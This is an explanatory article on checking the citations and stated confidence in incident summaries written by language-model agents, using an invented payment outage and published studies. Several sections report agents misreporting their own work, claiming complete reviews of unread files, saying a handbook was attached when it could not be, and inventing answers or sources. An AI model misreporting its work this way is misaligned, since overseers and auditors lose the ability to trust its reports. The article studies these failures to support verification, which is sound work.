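# Incident summaries written by language-model agents: checking their sources and their stated confidence

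## What a source-linked incident summary is and what it is judged on

An incident summary is a short account of something that went wrong in a computer system. It covers what happened, what it affected, what people did about it and, if known, why it happened. Organisations write one after a security breach or a service outage, and lately also after an AI system acting on its own has done damage. The summary is source-linked when each claim in it has a citation. A claim is one statement that a reader can check by itself. A citation identifies the record or records behind the claim. A record is one preserved piece of evidence with its own address, such as a log line, an alert, a chat message or the result of a database query.

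Most people who read an incident summary did not work on the incident, so they may be unable to correct its errors. For outages, the usual document is the postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up work. Senior engineers review the draft before it goes to the wider engineering team, checking, among other things, whether the impact assessment is complete and the root cause is deep enough. In security work, the readers are further removed from the incident. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) lists affected stakeholders, auditors, legal experts and other analysts who learn from past cases. They use the summary to learn what triggered the investigation, what the analysts did and which data or systems an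 attacker reached, so an error in it is a business and legal risk. Some incidents also bring a duty to report, and NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, recommends that organisations count incident notifications and data breach reports among their cybersecurity requirements.

Kramer and colleagues point out that analysts write down hypotheses while they work. A case file can therefore contain statements that contradict each other or soon went out of date, and whoever writes the summary has to distinguish hypotheses from findings.

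### How an agent gets from records to text

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. It becomes an agent when it also chooses actions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the steps. In an agent, the model chooses its steps and tools in a loop, using the result of each tool call as evidence of the current state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The relevant tools for an agent that writes incident summaries are log search, database queries and ticket lookups.

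The work has four steps: search, read, select and write. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) describe an agent of this kind that they built at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, to explain failures in the company's nightly tests. Given a failed test, the agent fetches the test's metadata, identifies the devices that took part and retrieves their logs until it judges the evidence sufficient. It then writes a report with fixed fields, including the root cause, the agent's confidence in it, the log entries that serve as evidence, the assumptions and the limitations. A failed test is less serious than an outage, but the steps for summarizing it are the same.

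Information can be lost at every step. A search can time out, or never reach the system that holds the answer. The model may also read only part of a record. Jansson and colleagues cut each log entry down to its timestamp and message, which shrank the log text by about 80%. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes a design in which the main agent sees only a short summary of each result and has to request the full version by its key. Shortening the material is sensible because long logs take a lot of computing to process, but it means that a claim can rest on a summary of a record the agent never opened. The model then drops most of what remains when it selects what to include, and it can turn a few cautious records into one confident sentence when it writes the summary.

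*ASTRA* (2026), a system for analysing support tickets, tries to restrain the writing step with instructions. Its log-reading component must quote at least one log line for every finding, describe what happened rather than why, and state when the logs alone do not determine the cause. An explicit statement that the available records are not enough to answer a question is called an abstention. The instructions do not verify the findings, and a model can still quote a real line and infer more from it than it contains.

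In-line citations, placed directly after the claim, let a reader check one claim at a time. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached, found them in 62% of those papers. The example below also uses in-line citations.

### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A web service that takes payments starts to fail soon after a new release. Engineers restore the previous release (a rollback), and the errors stop. Seven records of the incident remain.

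| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | Alert: errors from 10:02 |
| R2 | Deployment of version 4.2 at 09:58 |
| R3 | An engineer's message: "I think it's the connection pool" |
| R4 | Rollback at 10:33 |
| R5 | Errors gone by 10:41 |
| R6 | A query of the payment log that timed out |
| R7 | A customer's ticket reporting a double charge |

An agent writes six claims from these sources. A claim's confidence is the probability the summary assigns to it. Some days later, an investigation with better evidence finds C3 true and C5 and C6 false. It does not overturn C1, C2 or C4, which count as true from here on.

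| Claim | Text | Citation | Confidence | Supported? | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Errors began at 10:02 | R1 | 0.99 | Yes | True |
| C2 | Version 4.2 went out at 09:58 | R2 | 0.99 | Yes | True |
| C3 | The deployment exhausted the connection pool | R3 | 0.90 | No | True |
| C4 | A rollback at 10:33 was followed by recovery by 10:41 | R4, R5 | 0.95 | Yes | True |
| C5 | No customer was charged twice | R6 | 0.90 | No | False |
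| C6 | Customers were notified | None | 0.80 | No | False |

A claim is supported when it follows from the records it cites, whether or not it later proves true. C1 and C2 are supported because each restates its record. C4 needs both of its records, because R4 doesn't mention the recovery and R5 doesn't mention the rollback. Together they establish the order of events, which is all that "followed by" claims. They would not be enough to support a claim that the rollback fixed the errors.

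C3 is true, but its cited source, R3, supports only the smaller claim that an engineer suspected the connection pool. A connection pool is the limited set of database connections that a program's requests share, and when it runs out, further requests wait or fail. R3 contains no measurement of the pool and does not mention the deployment, and the summary omits the engineer's "I think". Citing R2 as well would not be enough, because a release four minutes before the first errors is as consistent with many other faults in that release as with an exhausted pool. The investigation later found better evidence, but a reader on the day had only one colleague's suspicion, presented with a confidence of 0.90.

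C5 fails differently, because the query in R6 timed out. Its empty result is not evidence that there was nothing to find, and R7, which no claim cites, directly contradicts C5. C6 has no citation, so a reader has no source to check.

### Four questions about one claim

A reader of C3 can ask whether it is true, whether R3 supports it, whether the model relied on R3 when writing it, and whether about 90% of claims marked 0.90 turn out to be right. People confuse these questions, partly because some papers use "faithfulness" for support and others use it for reliance, but each question requires different evidence. Checking whether C3 is true requires investigating the incident, while checking whether R3 supports it requires only the claim and its cited records. Finding out whether the model relied on R3 requires examining or rerunning the model. Checking the stated confidence requires many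 past claims with known outcomes.

C3 is true but unsupported. A claim can also be false but supported. If the clock behind the alert in R1 had run two minutes fast, the errors would have begun at 10:00 and C1 would be false, but R1 would still support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about question answering, where a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document is wrong. A citation check can therefore catch a writer who strays from the records, but not an error in the records themselves.

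Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measured a similar gap in *ProvenAI*. They ran a small model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each require evidence from more than one document. The model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, while its citations scored 71.6% against the benchmark's list of correct documents. Part of the gap may come from strict matching of answer strings. The citation score also compares only document titles, so a citation can count as correct even if no sentence in the document supports the claim.

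Consistency with the records is a weaker property than support, but it is often mistaken for support. A claim is consistent when no record contradicts it, and C3 meets that standard. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed the coding agent Claude Code through eight database incidents in a live messaging system. Five involved processes competing for the same data at the same moment, and in all five the agent began with a wrong diagnosis or a fix that failed. Pinto reports that its wrong hypotheses agreed with the evidence it could see. In one case the agent changed the code to release a database lock sooner, but the logs kept showing the same failure. The evidence that could have distinguished between causes, such as a live view of the locks, was in production systems that the agent could not query directly. A reasoning error also contributed in four of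 the five incidents, so better access alone would not have solved everything. Pinto both directed the agent and classified its hypotheses, so the label "consistent" depends on his judgment, though the commit history separately records which fixes were later replaced. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud incidents, includes a similar case in which a model correctly identified file upload as the failing component but blamed a generic backend fault, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

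Reliance concerns how the text was produced, so two summaries with identical wording can differ in it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", with a citation to a document that states it. The model may have taken the fact from the document, or it may have known the fact from training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. In the invented incident, the agent may have drawn C4 from R4 and R5, or it may have assumed that a rollback ends an outage and attached the records afterwards. The agent probably did rely on R3 when it wrote C3, even though R3 does not support the claim. Neither explanation can be confirmed from the finished summary, but some system designs rule out reliance. In 18% of the approaches that Schreieder and colleagues counted as using outside evidence, the system writes the text before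 it finds sources, so the text cannot have relied on them, even if they support it.

The experiments on reliance are only suggestive. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that the model Command R+ had cited, pasted them into other documents and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document had been chosen at random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. They interpreted this as a sign that the model was matching words to documents after writing the answer. But they tested only one model, from 2024, and the altered documents did contain the phrase, so citing them was not clearly a mistake.

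Faizan and Alharthi tested each document's influence more directly by removing one document at a time and regenerating the answer. In their worked example, the two citations exactly matched the benchmark's list, but one of the cited documents had weak influence by their measure, and seven uncited documents had more influence than it did. However, the ten documents averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so removing almost any of them changed almost all of the output. The cited document's influence was therefore weak only relative to the others.

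Reliance matters more when support is harder for the reader to check. Anyone can open R2, see 09:58 and accept C2, regardless of where the model got it. If the source is a forty-page trace that only a specialist can follow, the reader has to trust that the agent worked from the evidence. An agent that writes the usual explanation first and then looks for matching records will get unusual incidents wrong.

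Unlike the other three questions, the question about confidence can't be answered from a single claim. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often claims are true, so that 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are right. C3 and C5 both carry 0.90, and one proved true and the other false. A perfectly calibrated writer would see such a split in 18% of independent pairs, so this one is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Confidence can also be calibrated when the claims lack support. An agent that marks a hundred uncited guesses at 0.50 and gets fifty right is well calibrated, but its summary is useless to an auditor. Another agent might write only true claims, each drawn from a record that supports it, yet give far too little confidence by marking every one at 0.60.

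Practitioners at Westermo read reports with a confidence value that nobody had calibrated, and Jansson and colleagues found that they had trouble interpreting it. They still wanted low or medium confidence to appear early in the report, and they repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts. These are the opinions of six people about reports on two test failures. Their complaint about the confidence value is reasonable, though, because without a track record, a reader can use a value of 0.90 to judge how sure the text sounds but not how often such claims are correct.

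## The errors to look for in an AI-written incident summary

Security analysts at Google found errors like those in C3, C5 and C6 when they read AI-written summaries of real incidents. In a 2024 study, Kramer and colleagues recruited 18 analysts, 12 of them with more than ten years of experience, and selected 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The researchers gave each incident's case file, without its final summary, to Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked for a summary of two or three sentences. The model did not have to search for anything, so the study covers only errors of reading, selecting and writing.

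### How often the analysts found errors

Fifteen of the analysts compared the model's summary of an incident with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. When they explained their choices, they noted factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of the comparisons and missing details in 35%. They criticised the facts of the human summary in only 4%.

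| Incident type | Human summary preferred | Factual errors noted in the model's summary | Missing details noted in the model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 51% | 23% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 49% | 42% | 26% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| Malware | 79% | 40% | 62% |
| Phishing | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| All | 61% | 42% | 35% |

Analysts preferred human summaries most strongly for malware, where the model also left out important details most often. Factual errors varied less between incident types, and the differences were not significant. For mining and phishing, analysts were evenly split despite the model's errors, probably because the human summaries also had gaps. In 41% of all comparisons, analysts credited the model with relevant details, many of which the human author had omitted.

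The 42% is a share of comparisons, not of summaries, since each incident appeared about four times. The researchers coded both false statements and statements found nowhere in the case file as problems of fact, so the study doesn't show how often each occurred. The true share of flawed summaries may be higher than the comments suggest, because analysts spent a median of only 3 minutes 23 seconds on each incident and could choose a summary for its completeness without mentioning a factual error.

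In a second experiment, analysts summarized incidents they had not yet seen in the study, either from scratch or by editing the model's draft. They edited 75 drafts and reported that 59% needed at least a small factual correction. The median edit changed 27% of the text, although a quarter of the drafts changed by less than 1%. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 13 analysts surveyed afterward, seven preferred to start from a draft and five preferred to write alone. One of them said that fixing a draft with invented facts takes longer than writing a new summary.

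Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 judgments and the original in 11%, and saw no difference in the rest. This is weaker evidence for the model's drafts than it seems, because the original writers may have been short of time during a live incident, while the editors were taking part in an experiment. The edited summaries were also about 30% longer. A comparison with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment would have isolated the effect of the draft, but the study does not report one. The two analysts also did not count the errors that remained after editing.

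Gemini 1.5 Flash is now far behind current models, and the results come from one company, one prompt and readers who first saw each case after it had closed. A limited search found no replication with a model from 2025 or 2026. *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on incident reports for multi-stage attacks, still cites Kramer and colleagues for the claim that fully automatic summaries omit details and introduce errors. The percentages therefore record what one model did in 2024 and are not a reliable estimate of a current system's error rate.

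### Eight errors and their signs

The analysts' comments remain more useful than the percentages because they describe mistakes that a reader can learn to recognise. Most entries in the table below come from those comments, but the evidence on failed queries and invented sources comes mainly from later work. Where possible, the examples come from the payment incident.

| Error | Example | Visible sign |
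|---|---|---|
| A guess reported as a finding | C3: "The deployment exhausted the connection pool" | A definite cause in the claim, but "I think" or "maybe" in the cited record |
| An invented remedy | C6: "Customers were notified" | A reassuring action with no actor, time or citation |
| An action credited to the wrong person | "The customer requested the rollback", citing R4 | A person in the claim who does not appear in the cited record |
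| Inflated severity | "Customers were charged twice", citing R7 | A plural or a whole system in the claim, but one ticket or one machine in the record |
| A failed or empty query read as proof of absence | C5: "No customer was charged twice" | "No" or "none", with a query as the only source |
| An outdated hypothesis kept | "The payment provider is at fault", from a message its author later withdrew | A cited record that is older than other records on the same subject |
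| A codename taken for a malware name | "The attacker installed Bluebird", where Bluebird is the team's name for the case | A proper name found only in case titles and labels |
| An invented source | A citation to R8, when the records end at R7 | An identifier that matches no record |

A guess turns into a finding when the model shortens the text by dropping words like "I think". These words seem to add little, but the claim changes without them. One analyst in the Google study objected that the model had presented a guess about how a key leaked, and C3 has the same fault.

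An outdated hypothesis can remain in a summary because case files keep old entries when new ones are added, and the entry that overturns an idea often doesn't name the earlier entry it replaces. To leave out the old idea, the model has to link the two entries and identify the later one as settling the question. A case's status can also be out of date for this reason. One analyst had to delete a statement that the investigation was ongoing from the draft summary of a closed case.

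Invented remedies are hard to spot because they describe what a competent team would probably have done. In one summary, the model wrote that a project's owner was working to improve security measures, and in another that the team was working with the manufacturer. The analysts called both statements false. C6 is the same kind of error and could have serious consequences, because an organisation with a duty to notify its customers might rely on the claim and fail to notify them.

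Another summary changed both the actor and the action. The analyst had recommended to a support engineer that a user change their credentials. The model wrote that the support engineer "immediately advised the user" to do it. An auditor checking when the user received the warning would get a false answer.

An AI-written summary can overstate or understate the severity of an incident. One summary implied that a compromised machine was running a machine-learning model, which made the machine seem more important than it was. Another implied that security software had stopped malware before it could run, when the malware's first stage had run and only the second had failed. People make these errors too. One human author reported that an attacker had compromised a whole cluster of machines when the attacker had reached only one.

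The codename error involves the least invention. The model took the incident's codename from the case material and applied it to the malware. A member of the team would notice at once, but an outside reader might search for the name and find nothing, or find unrelated malware.

A single draft can contain several of these errors. One analyst corrected a draft in which the model had called contractors employees and claimed that one of two affected users had been identified, when neither had. The model also wrote that the case was closed because no action was needed, but the analyst on the case had closed it for lack of supporting data. Something similar happened in C5.

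### When a failed tool produces a clean result or a false story

R6 at least records that its query timed out. In other systems, the failure is lost before it reaches a model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures between April and June 2026 in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs on a single Mac. In each case, something was broken while every automated indicator looked normal.

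The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system denied permission, and the same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools that could have shown why. The tools returned no output, which the diagnosis recorded as "normal/empty". Wu later made the tools save their error messages separately and label a blocked query as blocked. Without that label, a summary stating that the diagnostics found nothing unusual would have been worthless even though it matched its records. The system also contained 67 automated checks that ran an empty command for months and counted as passed each time.

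Wu assigns four of the 22 failures to a class in which an error becomes plausible false content. The best documented of them began with one malformed character:

1. A nightly job used a model to collect themes from about 290 notes. The bad character interrupted the program that was writing a request to the model, so the server received an incomplete request and returned an error.
2. The job printed the error message to the channel that the next program read as data. "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" was then stored where the themes should have been.
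3. A second request asked a model to find connections between the themes. It received error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a site that hosts AI models.
4. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No such crisis had occurred. The most important fix changed one instruction, which now sends the job's error messages to a separate channel.

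An agent that summarises incidents may be more likely than other agents to confuse its own errors with the ones it is reading about, because it routinely reads error messages. A timeout in the failed service and a timeout in the agent's own log search can look almost the same in its context, the text a model has available when it writes. If the agent confuses them, it can report its own timeout as part of the incident.

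Another of the four failures resembles C3. The system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give a system program access to the whole disk. Weeks later, the backup investigation found that missing disk access was a real problem elsewhere in the system. Wu argues that this coincidence does not excuse the answer, because the model had no grounds for it at the time.

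In a third case, a script produced the misleading text after the call to the model had failed, so not all four cases involve a model inventing something. Another reason for caution is that Wu and the AI model Claude classified the failures without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The sample contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed. People found about 70% of them by reading the system's output, but this share is inflated because the sample excludes failures caught by tests. Readers can infer little about other systems from the frequencies. The causal chains are better evidence because Wu has published the full postmortems.

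### Work the agent did not do

An agent can also misreport its own investigation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to process all at once, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they scoped the review. The researchers compared each final report with the log of the agent's tool calls.

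In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The test was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as read. The agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, and it did not mention the gap in a further 27.5%. Across models, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in one of these ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

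The researchers had planted defects in the files to test whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew there might be unreported defects. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led them to read more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

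These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Incident evidence is often large and scattered too, though no one has run the same test on incident summaries. A claim of absence, such as "no other service was affected", depends on how much the agent searched. A reader should be wary of "all logs" or "a full review" when the summary doesn't list what the agent opened. Any such list is still the agent's own account, and checking it requires the log of tool calls.

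An agent may misreport its work even after it has noticed the problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a welcome email to a new employee. The agent noted that it could not read or attach the staff handbook, but two steps later it sent an email stating that the handbook was attached. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), researchers disabled every tool that could read a file and then asked agents to work from that file. Smyth and colleagues write in their summary that agents concealed the obstacle and reported success.

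### Invented sources

A citation to a source that does not exist is harder to notice than a missing citation, like the one in C6, because the reader has to try to open the source to find the error. Wu reports a case in which a model announced a software release that had never happened and made up a source label for it. The best measurements of this error concern scientific papers rather than incidents.

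A *Lancet* audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in May 2026, found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, 98.4% of which remained uncorrected, according to ThePrint. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Practical Neurology, the audit could not determine the cause. Deliberate misconduct may explain part of the rise. The audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz, told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI tool had inserted a fake reference into one of his own papers. The reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

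*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 78.8% of non-existent references in submissions to arXiv, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, pass its moderators. In biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still in the published version. ArXiv's moderators do not set out to check reference lists, so the first figure mostly shows how few of these references a general quality check catches. The second is more worrying, because editors and reviewers had another chance to find the errors.

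Citations to nonexistent sources are easier to catch in an incident summary because its records form a closed list. A program can quickly detect that R8 is not on the list. Finding that a real record, such as R3, does not support the claim that cites it takes more work.

### Why the errors read well

The analysts in the Google study complained about the readability of the model's summaries in 2% of comparisons and about their facts in 42%, so fluent writing did not indicate accuracy. An invented remedy also fits the text around it, because readers expect an incident summary to end with one.

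The prompt in that study reinforced the expectation. The security team asked the model to state what happened, what the investigation found, what people had done or were doing to resolve the problem, and the current status. The team also supplied two example summaries, one ending "No further action was required" and the other "There was no sensitive data in the project". They told the model to stick to facts and make no assumptions, but gave it no way to mark an answer as unknown. A model that followed the format closely would tend to produce a remedy and a reassuring final sentence whether or not the case file contained them. This plausibly explains the analysts' examples, but the researchers tried only one prompt and did not test the explanation.

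A model may still invent content when it is allowed to leave a field blank. Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 software bug reports under three fixed headings: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen. They instructed it not to invent information and to write "Not specified" where the report did not explicitly provide the information. Three of the researchers checked the results and found invented content in 12.3% of the segments and missing information in 47.9%. Some omissions may be due to the strict length limits. The test was small and used only one model. It had no version without the fixed headings, so it cannot show how much of the invention the headings caused.

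Agents fill similar gaps in conversation. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped agents when needed information was missing and recorded what they did next. In one test, a colleague asked which department had organised a meeting. DeepSeek's chat model answered Engineering, although nothing in its context supported this, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. In tests of this type, the models invented an answer or otherwise ignored the gap in roughly a quarter to a half of cases. Another model scored the responses and agreed with human graders only about three times in four. The tested models are also old by now. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on open conversation teaches models to offer a likely answer when they lack the real one, but they did not test this.

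Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations based on the rewards used in training. In the first, the person or program that scores an agent's work sees a persuasive final report but cannot fully check what the agent did. A report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims completion, so training penalises the admission. In the second, the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does what it reports. The scores therefore don't distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a later task is long or tedious. The first explanation calls for scorers that can inspect the agent's actions, and the second for harder training tasks, where an agent might claim work it has not done. The researchers did not test either explanation.

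Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and that OpenAI blamed scoring that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the file experiment were still misleading. This result shows that a large problem remained, but not how much the new training helped, because o3 did not take the same test.

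## Preserving records and identifiers so that a citation can be checked

To check a citation to R3, a reader has to find the record labeled R3 and confirm that its content hasn't changed since the agent read it. Both depend on what the system stored before the agent started writing the summary.

A reader can't check a citation to an identifier such as R3 without knowing which record it refers to. If an agent renumbers its inputs in every run, R3 may be an engineer's message in one run and a customer's ticket in the next. The stored link between an identifier and its record, called a binding, must therefore also specify the run.

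### What to store before the agent writes

The system should save six things while the agent works:

1. The original request, word for word, and the channel it came through. A ticket or log can contain text that looks like an instruction from the user, and only the stored request shows what the user asked for.
2. Every tool call with its inputs and its raw result, before any later step shortens them.
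3. The order of the calls and the time of each. Times alone are not enough, because the clocks of two systems can disagree.
4. Failed calls, with a status that separates a timeout, a refusal and a search that ran properly and found nothing.
5. The versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the software under investigation.
6. The binding table, with one row for each identifier.

For R6, the query that timed out, the stored entry might look like this:

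| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R6 |
| Address | Run 1, tool call 6, result |
| Call | Search the payment log for customers charged twice between 10:02 and 10:41 |
| Time | Started 11:20:00, stopped 11:20:30 |
| Status | Timed out |
| Rows returned | None |
| Versions | Model, instructions and log-search tool |

The first two rows are the binding. The status row matters for C5, "No customer was charged twice", because without it R6 would look like a successful search that found no double charges.

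Different claims have to be checked against different parts of this store. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks claims about an agent's recorded run. It rejects a claim about the order of events unless the claim cites exactly two distinct events. C4, which puts the recovery after the rollback, is a claim of this kind, so checking it depends on reliable times for R4 and R5. For a claim that the agent never used some tool, the system searches all the recorded calls, because no single record can establish an absence.

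The software that runs the tools should write this log, since an agent can misreport its own work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes intercepting the tool calls independently and comparing them with the agent's report to find calls that the agent invented, left out, or reported with the wrong tool or inputs. The agent's own account is still worth keeping. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) recommend storing it next to the tool log, marked as generated text so that nobody mistakes it for an observation.

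Keeping everything also means keeping passwords, customer data and private messages. *Poster* (2026) outlines a design named ProofWeave, whose shared ledger holds identifiers, hashes and encrypted references to the originals, but no raw prompts, full source files or credentials. This protects the data, but somebody still has to keep the originals, because a reader can't check a claim against a hash alone.

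### What addresses, snapshots and hashes prove

A stable address always leads to the same item, unlike a link to "the latest alert" or a line number in a log that deletes its oldest lines. A stable address can still be too coarse, for example if it leads to a forty-page trace. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) attaches a receipt to each claim, with a quotation from the record, the quotation's position and a hash. The paper argues that an ordinary citation doesn't tie the claim to the run that produced it, and that a log of the run doesn't identify the passage behind the claim.

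Many sources change after the agent reads them. Support staff may edit the ticket in R7, and a second attempt at the query in R6 may succeed. A snapshot, which is a copy of the source at one moment, lets the reader see what the agent saw. A successful second query would be new evidence and should get its own identifier.

A hash is a short string computed from a record's content. If someone changes "I think it's the connection pool" in record R3 to "It's the connection pool", the recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. This check works only if whoever changed the record could not also replace the stored hash.

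A matching hash does not show that the record was authentic or accurate when it was hashed. The hash will still match if the clock behind R1 ran fast or if a message was forged. Separate hashes also don't reveal a missing record. If someone deletes R7, the hashes of the other six records still match, and the only evidence against C5 is gone. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a design for agents that exchange messages over a shared protocol, therefore protects a whole set of records and the relations between them with one signed receipt.

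A digital signature identifies the signer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact or that the signed claims are true.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stable address | Which stored item the reader should open | Whether the item has changed |
| Snapshot | What the source contained when someone copied it | What it contained before or afterwards |
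| Hash | That the content has not changed since someone computed the hash | Who produced the content and whether it is true |
| Signature | Which signer produced the content | Whether the content is complete or true |
| Signed set of records | That nobody has since added, removed or reordered records | Events that nobody recorded |
| Binding | Which record an identifier names | Whether that record supports the claim |

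### The W3C PROV model

Systems that exchange such records need a common vocabulary for describing how one thing came from another. The usual one is *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from the web standards body W3C. It defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a claim. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as a database query does. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, including people and organisations as well as software.

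PROV connects these types through relations. In the payment incident, two tool calls generated the agent's copies of R4 and R5. The writing step used both copies and generated C4, which is attributed to the language model. Because an entity has fixed aspects, a PROV record can represent the ticket in R7 as two entities, one before an edit and one after it.

PROV distinguishes usage from derivation. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, W3C would not normally describe the painting as derived from that paint. Similarly, a log showing that the agent opened R3 does not prove that C3 came from R3. But if the log is complete and has no record of the agent opening R7, then R7 did not influence the summary.

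PROV also has no relation for support, so *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, adds "support" and "contradict" to the PROV relations. According to the survey, finding a contradiction requires comparing meanings. C3 could have a complete and accurate PROV history, from the message to the writing step to the claim, and still go beyond what the engineer wrote.

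### What two models did without the binding table

Yun and colleagues tested what happens when a reader gets the evidence but not the table that links each identifier to its item. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, in which agents carry out tasks for the user of a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agents had been asked to list, in a field named Basis, the identifiers of the inputs behind the action. The researchers applied a fixed rule to 96 runs to find an action with a text value to trace, such as an account number, and found one in 64 of the runs. The selection did not depend on whether the run had gone well.

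Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then read the evidence for each case and answered three questions: whether the value appears in the user's original request, which earlier records contain it, and which of those records the Basis cites.

The answer to the question about citations has an exact definition. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the identifiers in the Basis, and m the binding table, which turns an identifier into the address of a record. The answer is then

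J = H ∩ m(B),

the records that both contain the value and appear in the Basis. In 36 cases a reader can answer without m, because the Basis is missing or empty or because no earlier record contains the value. The other 28 cases require the table.

One of those 28 concerns the citation in-3. An agent opened a bill, and the result, stored at act-01.result, contained the recipient's account number. In its next action, the agent sent money to that account and gave in-3 as the Basis. In one version of the evidence, the reader received the tool log and the agent's written account, including the Basis. The other version added only the binding table, which had a row matching in-3 to act-01.result.

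Both versions establish that the bill contained the account number. Only the version with the table establishes that in-3 names the bill, since an identifier of this kind can also name another input, such as the user's request. Sonnet answered act-01.result both times. Yun and colleagues scored the two identical answers differently:

| Score | What it asks | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
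| Agreement with the complete record | Does the answer match the full saved run, including what the reader could not see? | 1 | 1 |
| Grounded correctness | Is the answer exactly what the supplied evidence justifies? | 0 | 1 |
| Supported definite finding | Is the answer grounded, and does it decide the question? | 0 | 1 |
| Justified abstention | Does the reader decline to decide when the evidence is insufficient? | 0 | 0 |
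| Unsupported assertion | Does the answer go beyond what the supplied evidence can establish? | 1 | 0 |

Grounded correctness is the sum of supported definite findings and justified abstentions, so a reader earns a point for correctly declining to answer. An answer can be wrong without being an unsupported assertion, as when a reader names one of two valid records but asserts nothing beyond the evidence. Citation recall and precision, unlike these scores, measure whether a record supports a claim in a summary.

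The results for the 28 cases were:

| Reader | Binding table | Supported definite findings | Justified abstentions | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but matching the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still identified every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Its errors came from treating the record that contained the value as the one the agent had cited.

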